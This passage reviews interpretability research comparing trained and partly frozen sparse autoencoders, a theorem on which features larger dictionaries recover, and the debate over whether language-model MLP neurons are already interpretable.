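The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. Probing measures how accurately the best single latent predicts a labelled concept, such as a text's topic. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to test whether the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language its people speak.

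| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and use the description to predict when the latent would fire. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one. The researchers conclude that autoencoders with restricted training match fully trained ones on these tests, so passing the tests does not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

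"Match" is generous, because the comparison uses whichever handicapped version did best on each test. No single version matches the trained autoencoder on every test, and the trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across layers and designs. The causal editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In one failed run on Llama-3-8B, an autoencoder that explained no variance still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained one. The frozen decoder in the table improved on 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained autoencoder did.

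The probing and description tests use only the latents' activations, so they can't test the decoder directions. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn which texts make each latent fire, so a latent can follow a recognisable concept even if the vector it adds is random. A readable description of a latent is therefore weak evidence about its decoder direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that with a frozen decoder the encoder mainly learns to select useful combinations of the random decoder directions.

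For reconstruction, learning the decoder matters more. Starting from uniformly random directions, training only the decoder explained more variance than training only the encoder in all six comparisons (two activation rules at three layers). The frozen decoder in the table scores higher because its random directions follow the covariance of real activations; with uniformly random directions it scored 0.430. But training either matrix alone never came close to the 0.852 reached by training both, so most of the reconstruction depends on the two matrices adapting to each other.

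The soft-frozen decoder is the most troubling comparison, but it is also the least frozen. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within reach of one of these starting directions is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. That is correct for an exact match, but a direction that turns 37 degrees towards a perpendicular feature ends up with a cosine of 0.6 to it, whereas the best of 73,728 untrained random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a substantial part of any feature's direction.

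Tightening the limit reduces this freedom. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing accuracy fell only to 0.637 and the causal editing score only to 0.681. Because the last two losses are small, these scores hardly depend on how closely the decoder can match the features, which supports the main criticism.

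Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design after noticing that ordinary training moved decoder directions very little at first. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.86 by the end, but at the 5% point most directions were still close to their random starting values. They measured the directions' movement at 5% and 10% of training, so the directions may have moved much further by the end.

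### Larger dictionaries and the most common features

Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders do find the model's features, starting with the most common. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of K features, that no feature always accompanies another, and that the coefficients vary enough. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. They prove that a good dictionary of m directions recovers feature i whenever

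p_i ≥ C T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. "Recovers" means that a decoder direction comes close to the feature's direction and that a latent fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so more of the rarer features pass the test.

The guarantee covers only a small part of the dictionary. If p_i is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, then T(m) is roughly proportional to m^(1−α), and the number of guaranteed features grows as m^(1−1/α). For α = 2 this is √m, so a dictionary must be four times as large to guarantee twice as many features. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share.

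The theorem does not involve an encoder. A dictionary counts as "good" if its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible when each input may have any code with K active entries. The theorem is therefore consistent with the failures that Korznikov and colleagues saw on synthetic data. Their autoencoders had as many latents as there were features, so the best possible loss was zero, and the autoencoders that left 29% of the variance unexplained did not meet the condition. The theorem describes what a nearly optimal dictionary contains, but training with a one-pass encoder may not find one.

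Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the number of latents from 512 to 131,072. If larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones, directions from a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries.

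Autoencoders trained on different datasets also shared 26% to 59% of their directions. When principal component analysis was used to find the directions of greatest variation in each dataset, at most 15% were shared, and usually about 1%, so similarity between the datasets doesn't easily explain the overlap between autoencoders.

This is better evidence than a reconstruction score because a nearly random dictionary would fail the test. If two decoder directions each kept a cosine of 0.8 with their own independent random start, the cosine between them would be only about 0.6² = 0.36, even if the parts they learned were identical. That is far below the threshold of 0.7.

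A recurring direction could still reflect the texts more than the model. About 11,000 latents matched between the largest Gemini and Nemotron autoencoders, with activations correlated at 0.7 or higher. Both models may represent the same concepts, or they may only place similar texts close together. An embedding is also the model's final output, so no later layer uses these directions. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next, where researchers could also check whether changing a recurring direction changes the model's behaviour.

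### The right direction with the wrong activations

When features form a hierarchy, even the theory does not fix every decoder direction. Take the earlier general feature with direction g_0 = (1, 0) and a specific feature with direction g_1 = (0, 1) that never occurs without it. Change the specific latent's decoder direction to g_1 − 0.5g_0, and raise the general latent's activation by half the specific latent's. For one unit of each feature, the general latent now fires at 1.5, and the sum is

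1.5 (1, 0) + (−0.5, 1) = (1, 1),

the same as before. Both latents fire on the same inputs as before, so neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents reveals which dictionary is correct. Yet the specific latent's direction now has a cosine of only 0.89 with the true one. Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only when the latents for such features fire, not where their decoder directions point.

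Absorption is the same exchange in the opposite direction, with part of g_0 added to the specific latent. Peng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes much stronger than the general one. The general latent would then need a negative activation to cancel the excess g_0, but activations in their setup can't be negative.

They also found real latents whose decoder directions looked right but whose activations did not. The table shows the latent for "starts with a" in the Gemini autoencoders. Peng and colleagues wrote the smaller dictionaries' directions as combinations of directions from the largest one, so the weight in the last row is 1 by construction.

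| Latents | Weight on the "a" direction | Fires on "ab" words | Fires on "ap" words | Fires on "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The latents in the first two rows have almost the same weight on the "a" direction, so comparing decoder directions alone would not show that the one in the larger dictionary misses most of these words. Other latents activate on the missed words instead, and their decoder directions mix "a" with "ab", "ap" or "as".

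The general latent returned in the largest dictionary, as the theory predicts, but this may be because more latents were active at a time, not because the dictionary was larger. The largest autoencoder had 128 active latents, while those with 2,048 latents in total had 32. When Peng and colleagues also used 128 active latents in the smaller dictionaries, the general latent no longer disappeared. This fits the earlier evidence that setting L0 too low mixes features together.

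### Are the neurons already the features?

Several researchers now question whether finding a model's features requires a learned dictionary. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, the image-recognition network InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across a group of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

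Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with at least 99% in the new version. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and then expanded to others connected to it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

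The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as a single job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some have several unrelated ones.

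Shone and Dunlap studied neurons by their outputs rather than by the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" for two inputs with little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder latents.

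Critics have mainly questioned how far the sparsity result generalises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons per token is complicated, even if each neuron is simple. For the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was 12% to 18%, including a group of always-on neurons that they had left untouched. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that the results may depend on the choice of texts, and proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

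### What remains if superposition is mild

Defenders of learned dictionaries can answer that most of this evidence concerns the neurons inside MLP layers, while many autoencoders work on the residual stream, which has no neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to be compressed in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the residual stream.

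Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, and every neuron adds its own output vector to the same 4,096-dimensional residual stream. That makes 458,752 output vectors, or 112 per dimension. Even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, these vectors could not all be perpendicular, so anything that reads one neuron's contribution from the stream has to deal with interference from others.

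Individual neurons also have separate directions for reading and writing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, because it always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. Its incoming weights determine when it activates. As in a transcoder, the two directions can differ even without superposition, because the neuron computes something new.

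In ordinary autoencoders, encoder and decoder directions differ if feature directions overlap, as in the original two-feature example, even when features don't outnumber dimensions. Heavier superposition can even shrink the difference. With 112 random directions per dimension and no noise, the earlier formula gives a cosine above 0.99 between the encoder and decoder directions.

The distinction would matter least for autoencoders trained on neuron activations. If each feature had its own neuron, the feature directions would be the neuron axes, which are perpendicular, so the encoder would have no interference to avoid. The feature directions in Nanda's autoencoder did not match the neuron axes, but it was trained on a one-layer model, and Cammarata's claim is about much larger, more recent models. Training an autoencoder on the MLP activations of Qwen3-32B would test that claim. If the claim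 is right, most decoder directions will lie close to single neuron axes.
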